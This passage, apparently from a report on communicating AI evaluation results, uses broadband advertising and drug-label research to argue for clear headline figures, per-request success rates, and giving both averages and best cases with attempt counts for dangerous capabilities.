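Extra figures may go unread. Only about a quarter of the people who saw the window advertisement with the 25% average could recall that figure and the box containing it, and many people in the broadband research said that customers would overlook small print. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly says that parents, teachers and doctors are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers about AI, and that a standard label like those on food might serve them better.

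The evidence supports showing a few figures where people will see them rather than omitting figures altogether. In the climate experiments, people understood better when the sentence itself included a number. The drug facts box replaced a page of small print with a short table, and the British committees chose a single figure partly because too much information confused people. An advertisement could therefore give one success rate and the main kind of failure, and link to a table with the rest.

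Averages can also hide large differences between users. One participant in the broadband research complained that an average could combine a customer who gets 1 Mbps with another who gets 200. In the refund example, a shop where half of all refunds are on discounted orders should expect the agent to get about 54% right, not 82%. Naming the main kind of failure warns such a shop but doesn't tell it what success rate to expect.

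Participants in the broadband research strongly favoured a link to an online speed checker, and CAP and BCAP recommended that providers promote one. The equivalent for AI would be success rates for each kind of request, or a trial on the customer's own records. A range would be a poor substitute, because most participants expected their own speed to fall within the range they saw.

Replacing the best case with an average would be a mistake when reporting dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues expect that both the average and the maximum will usually be informative. The average describes typical behaviour, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. A report can keep its best case and also give the number of attempts. A security team would learn that the attack is possible from either "the model can produce a working attack" or "experts obtained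 a working attack in 3 of 50 attempts, with safeguards off". The team could also estimate from the second wording that an equally skilled attacker would need about 17 attempts on average.
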